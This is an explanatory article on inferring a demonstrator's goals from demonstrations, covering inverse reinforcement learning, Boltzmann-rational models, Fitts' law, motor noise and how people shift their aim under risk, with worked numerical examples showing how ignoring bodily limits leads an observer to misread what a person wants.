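# Separating what a demonstrator wants from what their body lets them do

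## How goals are inferred from demonstrations, and where the body comes in

Reward inference means estimating what someone wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, records a person doing a task and searches for the reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, that best explains the recording. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to show than to write down. The inference is difficult because a person's movements reflect their body as well as their wishes.

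*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a user who wants to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The user demonstrates the task by controlling the arm remotely with a joystick (teleoperation). An expert could keep the cup level, but this user can only keep it from turning over completely, so coffee spills in every demonstration. The recording would be the same whether the user wanted the cup tilted or wanted it upright and could not manage it. If the robot assumes the user wanted it tilted, it will learn to spill coffee.

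### From behaviour to reward

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the cup. An *action* is what the demonstrator does in that state, such as pushing the joystick. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one demonstration, and the *reward function* assigns a number to each trajectory. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state.

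Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, presented three algorithms for IRL and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal.

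One response is to keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each, as Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. The observer begins with a prior probability P(r) for each reward function r, sees a trajectory ξ, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid r)\, P(r)$$

The term P(ξ | r), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with reward r would produce this trajectory. To compute it the observer needs a theory of how wants turn into behaviour. Most work uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant, beta:

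$$P(\xi \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

C is the *choice set*, all the trajectories the demonstrator could actually have produced. Beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose a lift passenger wants floor three and can press the button for floor three or floor four. The correct button has reward 1 and the wrong one reward 0. With beta = 2, the passenger presses the correct button with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. At beta = 0 the passenger is equally likely to press either button, and at beta = 5 the passenger presses the correct one more than 99% of the time. An observer can use the same model to infer the goal from the button pressed. If the observer initially thinks both floors equally likely and sees one press of the button for floor four, then with beta = 2 the observer should put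 the probability that the passenger wants floor four at about 0.88.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann model by showing that, of all the choice patterns in which a person's choices are on average within some margin of the best, it makes the fewest further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, random-utility models, in which people maximise a randomly perturbed reward. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that real human behaviour is far more complex than any model in current use. Even so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training AI systems from human feedback, still calls the Boltzmann model standard and notes that beta is usually fixed at one value for all the data.

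### Where the body enters the formula

Muscles and joints affect this likelihood indirectly, by determining which trajectories are in the sum, how commands become movements, and how much effort those movements take. The observer's assumptions about these make up the *body model*. An observer who ignores the body is still using a body model, one in which the demonstrator can do anything, does it exactly as intended, and expends no effort.

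The sum in the denominator runs over the choice set, so the probability of a demonstration depends on what else the demonstrator could have done. In the coffee cup example, suppose the observer starts by considering two rewards equally likely: an "upright" reward equal to the share of coffee left in the cup, and a "spill" reward equal to the share on the floor. Beta is 2, and the user spills three quarters of the coffee when the only other option was to spill all of it. With that choice set, the demonstration has probability 0.62 under the upright reward and 0.38 under the spill reward, so the observer correctly favours the upright reward. If the observer wrongly assumes that the user could also have spilled nothing, a quarter or a half, those probabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.26, and the observer assigns a 73% probability to the user wanting to spill.

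More data makes this worse. After ten identical demonstrations, the observer with the wrong choice set holds odds of about 22,000 to 1 for spilling, while one with the right choice set holds odds of about 150 to 1 for upright. The first observer's error is a *goal misreading*, a wrong inferred reward that comes from a wrong or missing body model. It is hard to guard against by inspection because nobody lists the options in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues call such implicit choice sets risky because the observer never sees them and may get them wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) sorts the possible errors into several classes by comparing the set the robot assumes with the one the human has.

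Motor noise, the difference between the movement a person commands and the one the body makes, calls for a change to the likelihood itself. The formula above treats the observed trajectory as the thing the person chose. The more general version in Jeon and colleagues has the person choose an option c that may lead to any of several trajectories, and puts the average reward over those trajectories in the exponent. If c is a motor command, the observer must then allow for every command that could have produced the movement on record:

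$$P(\xi \mid r) = \sum_{c} P(\xi \mid c)\, P(c \mid r)$$

The factor P(ξ | c) depends on the person's body, and P(c | r) depends on what they want. If the passenger in the lift example has a tremor that sends their finger to the neighbouring button 30% of the time, a press of "four" comes fairly often from people who want floor three. The probability that the passenger wants floor four then drops from 0.88 to 0.58. An observer who doesn't know about the tremor would still put it at 0.88.

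The last ingredient is effort, meaning the energy a movement takes and the strain or fatigue it causes. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* (Rigoux and Guigon, 2012) models movement as maximising expected reward minus foreseeable motor effort, with a weight on each and a discount for delay. The exponent in the likelihood then contains reward minus effort. Someone with a sore shoulder might value the mug on the top shelf at 1 and the one on the counter at 0.5, but reaching up takes 0.8 in effort and reaching forward takes 0.1. The net values are 0.2 and 0.4, so with beta = 2 this person takes the mug they like less about 60% of the time. An observer who ignores effort will tend to conclude that they prefer the mug on the counter.

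Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, put noise and effort into a single model. Inverse optimal control is the control-theory form of reward inference, and recovers the cost function that a movement minimises. In their equations the next state depends on the present state, on the motor command u, and on random disturbances, one of which grows with the size of u. A stronger push is therefore also a less accurate one, which motor control researchers call signal-dependent noise. The person chooses commands to minimise the expected value of

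$$\sum_{t} \left( x_t^{\top} Q\, x_t + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t \right)$$

where x is the state, Q says how much each departure from the task's target matters, and R says how much the commands themselves cost. In their examples Schultheis and colleagues take the dynamics and the noise as known and estimate Q and R from recorded trajectories. They justify the division by the state of knowledge in the laboratory, where researchers often have accurate models of the noise and know least about the costs. A household robot watching a stranger would have neither.

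Lowering beta to treat every bodily limit as a little extra randomness is a poor substitute for modelling the limits themselves. Beta spreads a person's errors over the options according to each option's reward, whereas a tremor spreads them according to distance from the intended movement, and an inability removes options altogether. In the coffee example with the oversized choice set, a lower beta slows the observer's shift towards the spill reward but does not reverse it, so the observer reaches the wrong answer for every beta above zero. Jonnavittula and Losey make the same point about their own version of the case.

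### Copying a movement and pursuing a goal

A robot can learn from demonstrations without estimating a reward. In behaviour cloning, a program fits a function from states to the actions the demonstrator took in them, and the robot acts on that function. IRL instead recovers a reward function first, and the robot can then train its own policy to be optimal for that reward, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

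Cloning copies the demonstrator's limits along with the skill. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that human operators in a standard set of simulated robot tasks used only a third to two thirds of the displacement the controller allowed at each step, and that policies trained on their recordings inherit the slow pace. A reward depends less on the demonstrator's body. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cloned policy depends on the dynamics it was trained under (the rules by which actions change the state), while a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics the learner has never encountered. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes Ng and Russell's related argument that a reward function is often a much more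 parsimonious description of behaviour than a policy.

A robot that infers the demonstrator's goal can finish a task much faster than one that copies the demonstrator's movements. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people taught a robot arm to pick up an object using a joystick that moved one axis at a time. The cloned policy reproduced their halting motion and took 100 seconds, while a policy trained on an inferred reward, which measured only progress towards the goal, took 12 seconds. In a simpler grid world, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and went along two edges to reach the far corner. The learner could also move diagonally, and with the inferred reward it cut straight across, through squares that no demonstration had visited.

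This freedom also makes misreading the goal more harmful. A robot that clones the coffee demonstrations spills about three quarters of the cup, as the user did. A steadier robot that has inferred the upright reward delivers a full cup, but one that has inferred the spill reward pours out everything, which is worse than anything the user showed it. If the candidates include a reward for spilling exactly three quarters, the robot only matches the demonstration, but it does so on purpose and will keep doing so however well it can hold a cup. Li, Jain and colleagues see the same weakness in ordinary IRL because, they argue, it infers rewards that reflect the demonstrator's constraints. They avoid this by defining reward through progress to a goal state, which restricts their method to tasks that have one.

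### Crediting people with actions they cannot take

Steinhardt and Evans gave an early warning about this kind of error in a post that the AI Alignment Forum later included in its sequence on value learning. They write that an observer may be wrong about a person's available actions, information, or long-term plans. An observer who wrongly believes that someone can take an action may draw strange conclusions, such as "that they highly value not taking that action".

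Under the Boltzmann model, an observer who overestimates what a demonstrator can physically do can infer a strong preference that she doesn't have. A woman who uses a wheelchair takes the lift to her office every day, and an observer mistakenly believes that she could climb the stairs. With two options, the probability that she takes the lift on a given day is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more she values the lift. This probability rises with d, so each day she takes the lift raises the observer's estimate of d, and only the observer's prior limits the increase. The observer concludes that she detests stairs. If a machine could later carry her up a staircase to somewhere she wanted to go, the inferred reward would count heavily against the trip.

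Steinhardt and Evans tied the problem to human values because others, most notably Stuart Russell, had proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn those values. Such systems might in time be far more powerful than any person and act on a far wider scale. A learner can check its predictions against what people do, but it can't check its inferred rewards against what they want, because nobody observes values directly. In one of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict the right action 99% of the time, but it will wrongly predict that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal. Having a stronger body, or a robot's, is a shortcut of this kind.

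Steinhardt and Evans caution against relying on more data to identify the true explanation, though they think it reasonable to expect that explanation to predict behaviour better. They cite language modelling, where simple statistical models had out-predicted models built on grammatical structure. In the coffee example, the correct body model did predict better, assigning the demonstration a probability of 0.62, while the wrong one assigned it at most 0.26. That advantage disappears once the candidates include a reward for spilling exactly three quarters, because a large enough reward of this kind predicts the tilted cup almost every time.

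Their simulation involves limited willpower rather than a physical limit, but the mechanism is the same. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One observer assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown size, and after six days is very confident that she does not care about the task. A second observer allows that she may overweight the present, and never becomes confident that she does not care. When Alice finally does the work, the first observer attributes all her behavior to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting point.

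## Speed, accuracy and motor noise

People take longer to hit a small target than a large one at the same distance, because their fast movements are less accurate than their slow ones. An observer who overlooks this trade-off can wrongly infer a preference from a slow movement, but the trade-off is regular enough to predict and allow for.

### Fitts' law

Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, asked sixteen college students to tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus, as often as they could in fifteen seconds. He varied the width of the plates from a quarter of an inch to two inches, and the distance between their centres from two inches to sixteen. He told the students to put accuracy before speed, and with a light stylus they missed only 1.2% of the time. When the plates were eight inches apart, a tap took an average of 279 milliseconds with two-inch plates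 and 580 milliseconds with quarter-inch plates.

Movement time depended mainly on the ratio of distance to target width. Fitts measured the difficulty of a movement in bits, as log₂(2D/W) for a distance D and target width W. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Four of his combinations of distance and width had a difficulty of 4 bits, ranging from a two-inch movement onto a quarter-inch plate to a sixteen-inch movement onto a two-inch plate, and their average times were all between 357 and 392 milliseconds. He found a similar pattern when other students moved washers between pegs and pins between holes.

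Fitts was testing the idea that people process a roughly constant number of bits per second. Researchers now usually write his law as a straight line:

$$T = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

Here T is the movement time, a is a fixed time for any movement, and b is the extra time for each bit. In a line fitted to Fitts' averages for the light stylus, a is about 13 milliseconds and b is about 95 milliseconds per bit.

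Suppose a woman whose Fitts's law constants are a = 50 milliseconds and b = 100 milliseconds per bit reaches 160 mm to press a button. If the button is 20 mm wide, 2D/W is 16, the difficulty is 4 bits, and the movement takes 450 milliseconds. If it is 5 mm wide, 2D/W is 64, the difficulty is 6 bits, and the movement takes 650 milliseconds. She may want to press both buttons equally much, even though she takes 200 milliseconds longer to reach the narrower one.

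### Why faster movements are less accurate

Fitts attributed the limit to the brain's capacity to organise and monitor a movement, partly because a stylus sixteen times as heavy slowed people only a little. Harris and Wolpert, in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (1998), attributed it instead to noise that increases with the strength of the commands to the muscles. Motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles, fire more variably when their average rate is higher, with a standard deviation of 10 to 25% of that average.

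A mass sliding on a frictionless table shows why the kind of noise matters. Pushing it the same distance in half the time takes four times the force. If the random errors in the force were the same size for every push, the faster movement would be more accurate because the errors would have less time to build up, and its endpoints would have about 35% of the slower movement's spread. If the errors grow in proportion to the force, they are four times as large for the faster movement. This outweighs the effect of the shorter time, so its endpoints have about 41% more spread than the slower movement's.

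Signal-dependent noise limits how small a spread a person can achieve for a given distance and duration. Harris and Wolpert proposed that people choose the shortest duration whose spread still fits the target. They simulated an arm with realistic inertia and sluggish muscles, required its finger to touch the target on 95% of attempts, and computed the shortest time that met this requirement. The times followed Fitts' law, and the results for targets of different widths lay on the same line.

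This kind of noise could also explain the small effect of the heavy stylus. A heavier object takes more force to move, which adds noise, but a given error in force moves it less.

### Mistaking slowness for a preference

Suppose the woman in the example can reach for the 5 mm button in either 450 or 650 milliseconds. At the faster pace she would hit a 20 mm button 95% of the time. If her endpoints follow a bell curve, she hits the 5 mm button only about 38% of the time at that pace, but 95% of the time at the slower one. If a successful press is worth 1 to her and she follows the Boltzmann-rational model with beta = 2, she takes the slower pace on 76% of her attempts.

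An observer who believes that both paces always succeed can explain that 76% only by assuming that she likes to move slowly. The model then gives slowness a value of 0.57, more than half the value of pressing the button. A robot with this reward would move slowly even if it could press the button quickly and accurately. Watching her press the 20 mm button might not correct the mistake, because the observer could decide that she likes moving slowly only near small objects.

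In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to label movements as careful or not careful from their speed alone, as seen by a humanoid robot's camera. The training recordings showed volunteers moving glasses that were either full to the brim with water or half full of coins. The researchers wanted a robot to be able to treat an object as carefully as its human partner did.

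In live tests with new volunteers, the network labelled 81% of movements correctly when people had to steer around obstacles, and 65% when they moved glasses to and from shelves. On short moves across a clear table, it labelled only 2.5% of the movements with full glasses as careful, and the volunteers' movement times did not differ significantly whether the glasses held water or coins. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that either the volunteers took no special care or speed alone was not enough to detect it.

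The network also has no information about the size of the spot where the glass has to go. By Fitts' law, a person will slow down to set a glass of coins on a small coaster, and a person with unsteady hands will slow down with either glass. The network could label all of these movements as careful.

Slowness near a fragile object is harder to interpret because it does serve something the person wants. In *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, Liu and Todorov had eight people reach around an obstacle to a target held by a robot. In one condition they had to touch the target gently, and a computer played an explosive sound if they pushed it more than 4 mm. In the other they were free to hit it. When free to hit the target, people took less time, and their hands moved two to three times as fast just before contact.

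Even when participants were free to hit the target, they slowed from a peak of 175 cm per second to 39 cm per second before contact. An observer who saw only those trials might infer that they wanted to be gentle, though the task did not require it. In the gentle condition, the observer would be right that gentleness mattered but could still mistake the slow approach for part of the goal. The task required only a soft contact, which a robot with better brakes could make after approaching much faster.

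Speed carries some information about how much a person values a target, but it also depends on how hard the target is to hit. In Fitts' experiment, every hit counted the same, yet the students took twice as long to tap the narrowest plates as the widest ones at the same distance. An observer who ranked the plates by speed would wrongly conclude that the students preferred wide ones.

A better method is to subtract the time that Fitts' law predicts and interpret only the remainder. The observer needs the right values of a and b for the person and the limb, and Fitts expected capacity to vary considerably between limbs and muscle groups. If the observer assumes a b of 100 milliseconds per bit for someone whose b is 150, then 300 milliseconds of a 6-bit movement remain unexplained, and the observer may mistake them for reluctance.

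### Mistaking scatter for indifference

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person makes an error more often the less it costs. Suppose that missing the centre of a target by a distance x costs a person kx², where k measures how much they care about accuracy. The probability of landing at x is then

$$P(x) \propto \exp(-\beta k x^2)$$

This is a bell curve with variance 1/(2βk), so an observer who takes β as fixed can measure the variance and solve for k. The formula has no term for motor noise, so if one person's taps have a standard deviation of 2 mm and those of another, who has a tremor, have one of 4 mm, the observer concludes that the second person cares a quarter as much.

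Motor noise depends on speed and force, so one person's scatter can also change while their wishes stay the same. In another of Liu and Todorov's experiments, seven people reached for a target 30 cm away that sometimes jumped 5 cm to one side. Their endpoints were more scattered after a late jump than after an early one, although the instructions were the same. Liu and Todorov attribute this to signal-dependent noise, since any correction adds noise and a late jump leaves less time to remove it. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that people cared less about the target when it moved late.

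The Boltzmann model is useful for reward inference because it assumes that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward. A perfectly rational person always takes the best option, so their choices don't show how much better it is than the others. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that a Boltzmann-rational person can reveal arbitrarily more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. But when the errors come from the muscles, an observer who relies on this assumption will draw conclusions about the reward that the errors don't support.

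Chan and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, such as overestimating their control over chance events. An observer who treated these people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. These biases affected planning, so the result applies to motor noise only by analogy. In both cases, the observer is wrong about where the errors come from.

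One remedy is to estimate beta for each person instead of fixing it in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting beta too high is particularly harmful, and that a beta learned from data can approximate many known biases. A lower beta would remove the error about the person with the tremor. But the observer would have to estimate beta from a task with known stakes, because the taps determine only the product of beta and k.

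A single beta still can't represent noise that changes with speed. On the frictionless table, halving the duration doubles the variance of the endpoints, so the observer's estimate of how much the person cares also halves. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this by including signal-dependent noise in the likelihood.

No model of a person's motor noise will be exact, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under mild assumptions about how the person behaves, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so even a rough model of motor noise would be worth having.

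An observer can also test a model of motor noise before relying on it, by checking whether it predicts a person's scatter on a task where the value of a hit is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that a model that fails to explain people's behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward from behaviour alone.

### What the shape of the scatter reveals

The size of the scatter is a poor guide to what a person wants, but its shape is more informative. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) put forward a theory of movement that explains why. On this theory, called optimal feedback control, the brain keeps estimating where the body is and selects each command to minimise the expected cost of the rest of the task, rather than following a path chosen in advance. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity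 Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for modelling how people select muscle signals in aimed movements.

Todorov and Jordan show in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that a person who moves optimally corrects a deviation from their average movement only when it interferes with the task. Any other correction would take effort and add noise for no benefit.

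One of their simulated tasks has two points that must stop with their midpoint at zero. A simplified version with a single correction shows the principle at work. Let x₁ and x₂ be the errors of a person's two hands, u₁ and u₂ the corrections, and r the price of effort. The person minimises

$$(x_1 + x_2 + u_1 + u_2)^2 + r\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$$

The best correction for each hand is −(x₁ + x₂)/(2 + r). With r = 0.5, if both hands are 1 cm too far right, each moves back 0.8 cm. If one is 1 cm too far right and the other 1 cm too far left, the midpoint is already correct and neither hand moves. Over many attempts, the spread of the midpoint shrinks to a fifth, while the spread of the distance between the hands stays the same.

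Todorov and Jordan use the *cost-to-go*, the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from a given state, to extend this to a broad class of tasks. They call a deviation redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. Their local analysis shows that an optimal controller corrects deviations that raise the cost-to-go and leaves redundant ones alone. Signal-dependent noise raises the cost of every correction, much as a larger penalty on effort would.

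An observer can reverse this reasoning and look for the goal in the directions where the scatter is small. When Todorov and Jordan changed the task so that the two points had to stop together at any location, the scatter changed direction to match. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two small targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at those two targets, and shrinking one of them reduced the variation there further.

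In *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (Diedrichsen, 2007), people reached with both hands while a device sometimes pushed one hand off course. When each hand moved its own cursor, only the pushed hand corrected its movement. When both hands moved a single cursor, placed at the average of their positions, both hands corrected theirs, as early as 190 milliseconds after the start. The two conditions used the same movements and differed only in the goal.

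Liu and Todorov compared a bull's-eye with a target made of vertical stripes, where people had to touch as close as possible to the central stripe. Endpoints varied about equally vertically and horizontally on the bull's-eye, but significantly more vertically on the stripes. The same people could correct sideways errors, so they attribute the extra vertical variation to "an absence of a need to correct" rather than an inability.

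The body also affects the shape of the scatter. In one of Liu and Todorov's models, the noise is three times as large along the direction of a push as across it, so a person aiming at a round target could still produce an elongated scatter. The observer should therefore compare the scatter from the same movement across different targets instead of interpreting one pattern alone.

A person may also shape the scatter without making visible corrections. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduced a scatter stretched along a line-shaped target without sensory feedback. The simulated arm tensed opposing muscles in advance, which made it stiff in the direction that mattered for hitting the target. The scatter still reflects the goal, but an observer who looked only for corrections would miss it.

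People leave some errors uncorrected even though they matter. When the target jumped late in the 30 cm reach, people stopped short of its new position. They had about 400 milliseconds left, which was enough time, since Fitts' law predicts a little under 300 for a movement of that size. Liu and Todorov argue that people undercorrect because a large last-minute correction takes effort, adds noise and makes it harder to stop. People fell less far short in the later experiment, where they could hit the target instead of stopping at it. An observer who took the average endpoint for the goal would misplace it, as would one who ignored that people tend to aim off target to allow for their own errors.

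### Telling care from clumsiness

An experimenter can separate care from clumsiness by changing the target's width while keeping the distance and the stakes the same. The table gives the expected results when the button in the earlier example shrinks from 20 mm to 5 mm.

| The person | Movement time | Scatter of endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| wants to hit the button and has ordinary motor noise | rises by about 200 milliseconds | shrinks to fit the button |
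| wants to hit it but is clumsy | rises by more than 200 milliseconds | shrinks, perhaps too little |
| likes moving slowly and has time to spare | long for both buttons | small for both buttons |
| does not care about hitting it | stays the same | stays the same |

The students in Fitts' tapping experiment behaved as if they wanted to hit the target. When the plates were eight inches apart, narrowing them from two inches to a quarter of an inch doubled the time per tap, while misses rose only from 0.9% to 2.8%. A Boltzmann-rational model that models only where taps land, and leaves out speed, would not predict the longer times.

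The test also works on corrections within a movement. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018) vibrated people's upper-arm muscles as they reached for a narrow or a wide target. The vibration changes a person's sense of where the arm is without moving the arm, so any change in the path comes from the person's response. People responded less strongly when the target was wide, a difference that would not appear in someone too clumsy to correct at all.

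The test can fail when someone has a severe tremor. If slowing down doesn't steady a man's hand, and he has learned not to bother, his time and scatter will be the same for both buttons, as they would be if he didn't care. The experimenter could then let him choose between a wide button and a narrow one that do the same thing. If he wants to succeed, he should tend to pick the wide one, whereas someone indifferent to the result has no reason to prefer it.

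Outside a laboratory, small and large objects usually differ in value as well as difficulty, so a difference in how a person moves towards them could reflect either. A household robot would do better to watch someone put the same glass down on a wide tray and on a small coaster, where mainly the width of the target changes.

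## Aiming off target to allow for one's own errors

People who can't be sure of hitting where they aim often aim to one side of their target, away from whatever would be worse to hit by mistake. Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, give the example of a penalty kick in football. An accurate player can aim close to the post, where the goalkeeper is less likely to reach the ball. A less accurate player would often miss the goal from that aim, and scores more by aiming nearer the middle. Both players want to score, but an observer who assumed that each aims exactly where they want the ball to go would conclude that they want different things.

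A person's *aim point* is the place they plan to hit, which researchers usually estimate by averaging many endpoints. The best aim point depends on the rewards and on the person's motor noise, so an observer has to know the noise to infer the rewards from the aim point.

### Pointing for points

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy published the standard experiment in 2003. Zhang, Daw and Maloney describe its design in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (2013). People had to touch a screen quickly. A touch inside a green circle earned 100 points, and a touch inside a neighbouring red circle lost 100 or 500. Where the circles overlapped, both amounts counted. Each circle had a radius of 9 mm, and their centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart.

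The best aim point varies widely between these conditions. For a person whose endpoints have a standard deviation of 4 mm, the best aim point is about 0.4 mm from the centre of the green circle when touching the red circle loses 100 points and the two circles just touch. It is almost 7 mm from the green centre when the penalty is 500 points and the red circle's centre lies on the edge of the green one. The participants moved their aim as the conditions changed, and each won between 92% and 107% of what the best aim would earn on average. A lucky run of touches can take a person above 100%.

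Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, tested whether people adjust when their motor noise changes. Nine people reached for a green circle 10 mm across, which was worth one or two points. In some blocks, touching an overlapping red circle lost them five points. In one session, stripes filled the screen during each reach, and halfway through the reach they drifted left or right or stayed still. A person's hand follows such motion by reflex. The participants couldn't predict the direction or correct for it in time, so their touches became more scattered from side to side. Horizontal variance rose to between 2.5 and 3.8 times its earlier value in eight of the nine people, while vertical variance stayed about the same.

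When there was no penalty for hitting the red circle, people aimed at the centre of the green one. When they lost five points for hitting it, they aimed away from the red circle, and the eight people whose scatter had grown aimed further away than before. The stripes did not push the ninth person's hand, and that person aimed at the same places in both sessions. This suggests that people were responding to their own noise and not to the sight of moving stripes.

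People also allow for errors in timing. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, rewarded movements that ended within a time window and penalised some that ended too early or too late. Participants compensated almost optimally for the variability in their own timing. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, made a target lose value as time passed, so people had to choose how much accuracy to give up for speed. The performance of 13 of their 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

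### Calculating the best aim point

A one-dimensional example shows how noise and rewards combine. Suppose a woman reaches quickly for a vertical strip of width w on a touch screen. Touching the strip sends a message, which is worth G to her. Touching to its left deletes the message, which is a loss of L to her, and touching to its right does nothing. Her endpoints follow a bell curve with standard deviation s around her aim point, which lies a distance a to the right of the strip's centre.

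If she moves her aim slightly to the right, some touches that would have landed just left of the strip now land on it. Each of these turns a loss of L into a gain of G, and so is worth G + L. Some touches that would have landed just inside the right edge now miss, and each of these loses her G. At the best aim point the two effects cancel:

$$(G + L)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w/2 + a)^2}{2s^2}\right) = G\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w/2 - a)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

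Taking logarithms and solving for a gives

$$a = \frac{s^2}{w}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{L}{G}\right)$$

If the strip is 20 mm wide, s is 5 mm and deleting the message is five times as bad as sending it is good, she should aim 2.2 mm to the right of centre. This reduces her chance of deleting the message from 2.3% to 0.7% and raises her average result from 0.84 G to 0.90 G, even though she misses more often on the harmless side.

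The shift grows with the square of the noise but only with the logarithm of the penalty. If her noise doubled, she should aim four times as far from the centre. If the penalty doubled from five to ten times G, she should move her aim by only another 0.8 mm.

### Inferring the penalty from the aim point

An observer who ignores motor noise will conclude that the woman wants to touch a spot 2.2 mm to the right of the centre. On this screen the mistake does little harm. But suppose a robot learns this reward and then uses a screen with the delete area to the right of the strip. It will aim 2.2 mm to the right of the centre, towards the delete area. If the robot is as unsteady as she is, it will delete the message 6% of the time, compared with 0.7% if it had aimed 2.2 mm to the left of the centre.

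An observer who knows about noise can solve the formula for the penalty instead:

$$\frac{L}{G} = \exp\!\left(\frac{a\,w}{s^2}\right) - 1$$

The noise is now inside an exponential, so a modest error in s causes a large error in the penalty. The table shows what an observer would infer from the same aim point under different assumptions about her noise.

| Assumed standard deviation | Inferred penalty, as a multiple of G |
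|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 1,295 |
| 4 mm | 15 |
| 5 mm (correct) | 5 |
| 6 mm | 2.5 |
| 10 mm | 0.6 |

The observer who assumes her noise is 2.5 mm thinks she has steady hands but still aims well away from the delete area, and concludes that she must dread deleting the message. A robot with this inferred penalty and her true noise of 5 mm would aim 9 mm from the centre, only 1 mm inside the strip's right edge. It would almost never delete the message, but it would fail to send it 42% of the time.

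An observer can't infer the aim point or the noise from a single demonstration. Although the woman aims right of centre, a third of her touches land left of it. With many repetitions, the average of her endpoints approaches her aim point and their spread approaches s, but the penalty is still hard to estimate. After 100 touches, the average endpoint typically differs from the aim point by about 0.5 mm. An observer who knew s exactly but made an error of that size would estimate the penalty at about 3 or 8 times G, depending on the direction of the error, instead of the true 5 times G.

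Another problem with repetition is that people do not always aim at the same place. If the woman's aim varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 mm, that variance adds to the variance from motor noise, and her endpoints have a standard deviation of 5.8 mm. An observer who attributes all of this spread to motor noise will estimate the penalty at 2.7 times G, about half its true value.

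Wolf and colleagues account for drifting aim by calculating an upper and a lower limit on motor noise. The upper limit is the spread of the endpoints around their overall average, which includes any drift in the aim. The lower limit is their spread around a moving average of each trial and its nearest neighbours. This underestimates the noise because the moving average follows some of the noise as well as the drift. The true noise should lie between the two limits, so the method gives a range of best aim points instead of a single one.

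Another approach is to measure each person's noise in a separate task with an obvious aim point. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* did this by having 16 people reach repeatedly for a fixed target. Their motor noise averaged 3.0 degrees of reach direction, with a between-person standard deviation of 1.3 degrees, so one person's value would be a poor guide to another's. Wolf and colleagues decided against measuring noise separately because it depends heavily on the task and the target, though they accept that such estimates might carry over to similar tasks.

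The observer must also know what counts as a good result. The strip example assumes that every touch on the strip is equally good. Someone who wants to land close to a line, and minds large errors more than small ones, may need a different aim point, especially if their errors are larger on one side. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* shifted people's reaches by random amounts drawn from a lopsided distribution. It calculated one best aim for minimising squared error and another for hitting the target as often as possible.

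### How people depart from the best aim

The penalty formula also assumes that the woman has found the best aim point. In several experiments people did not find theirs, and practice helped little.

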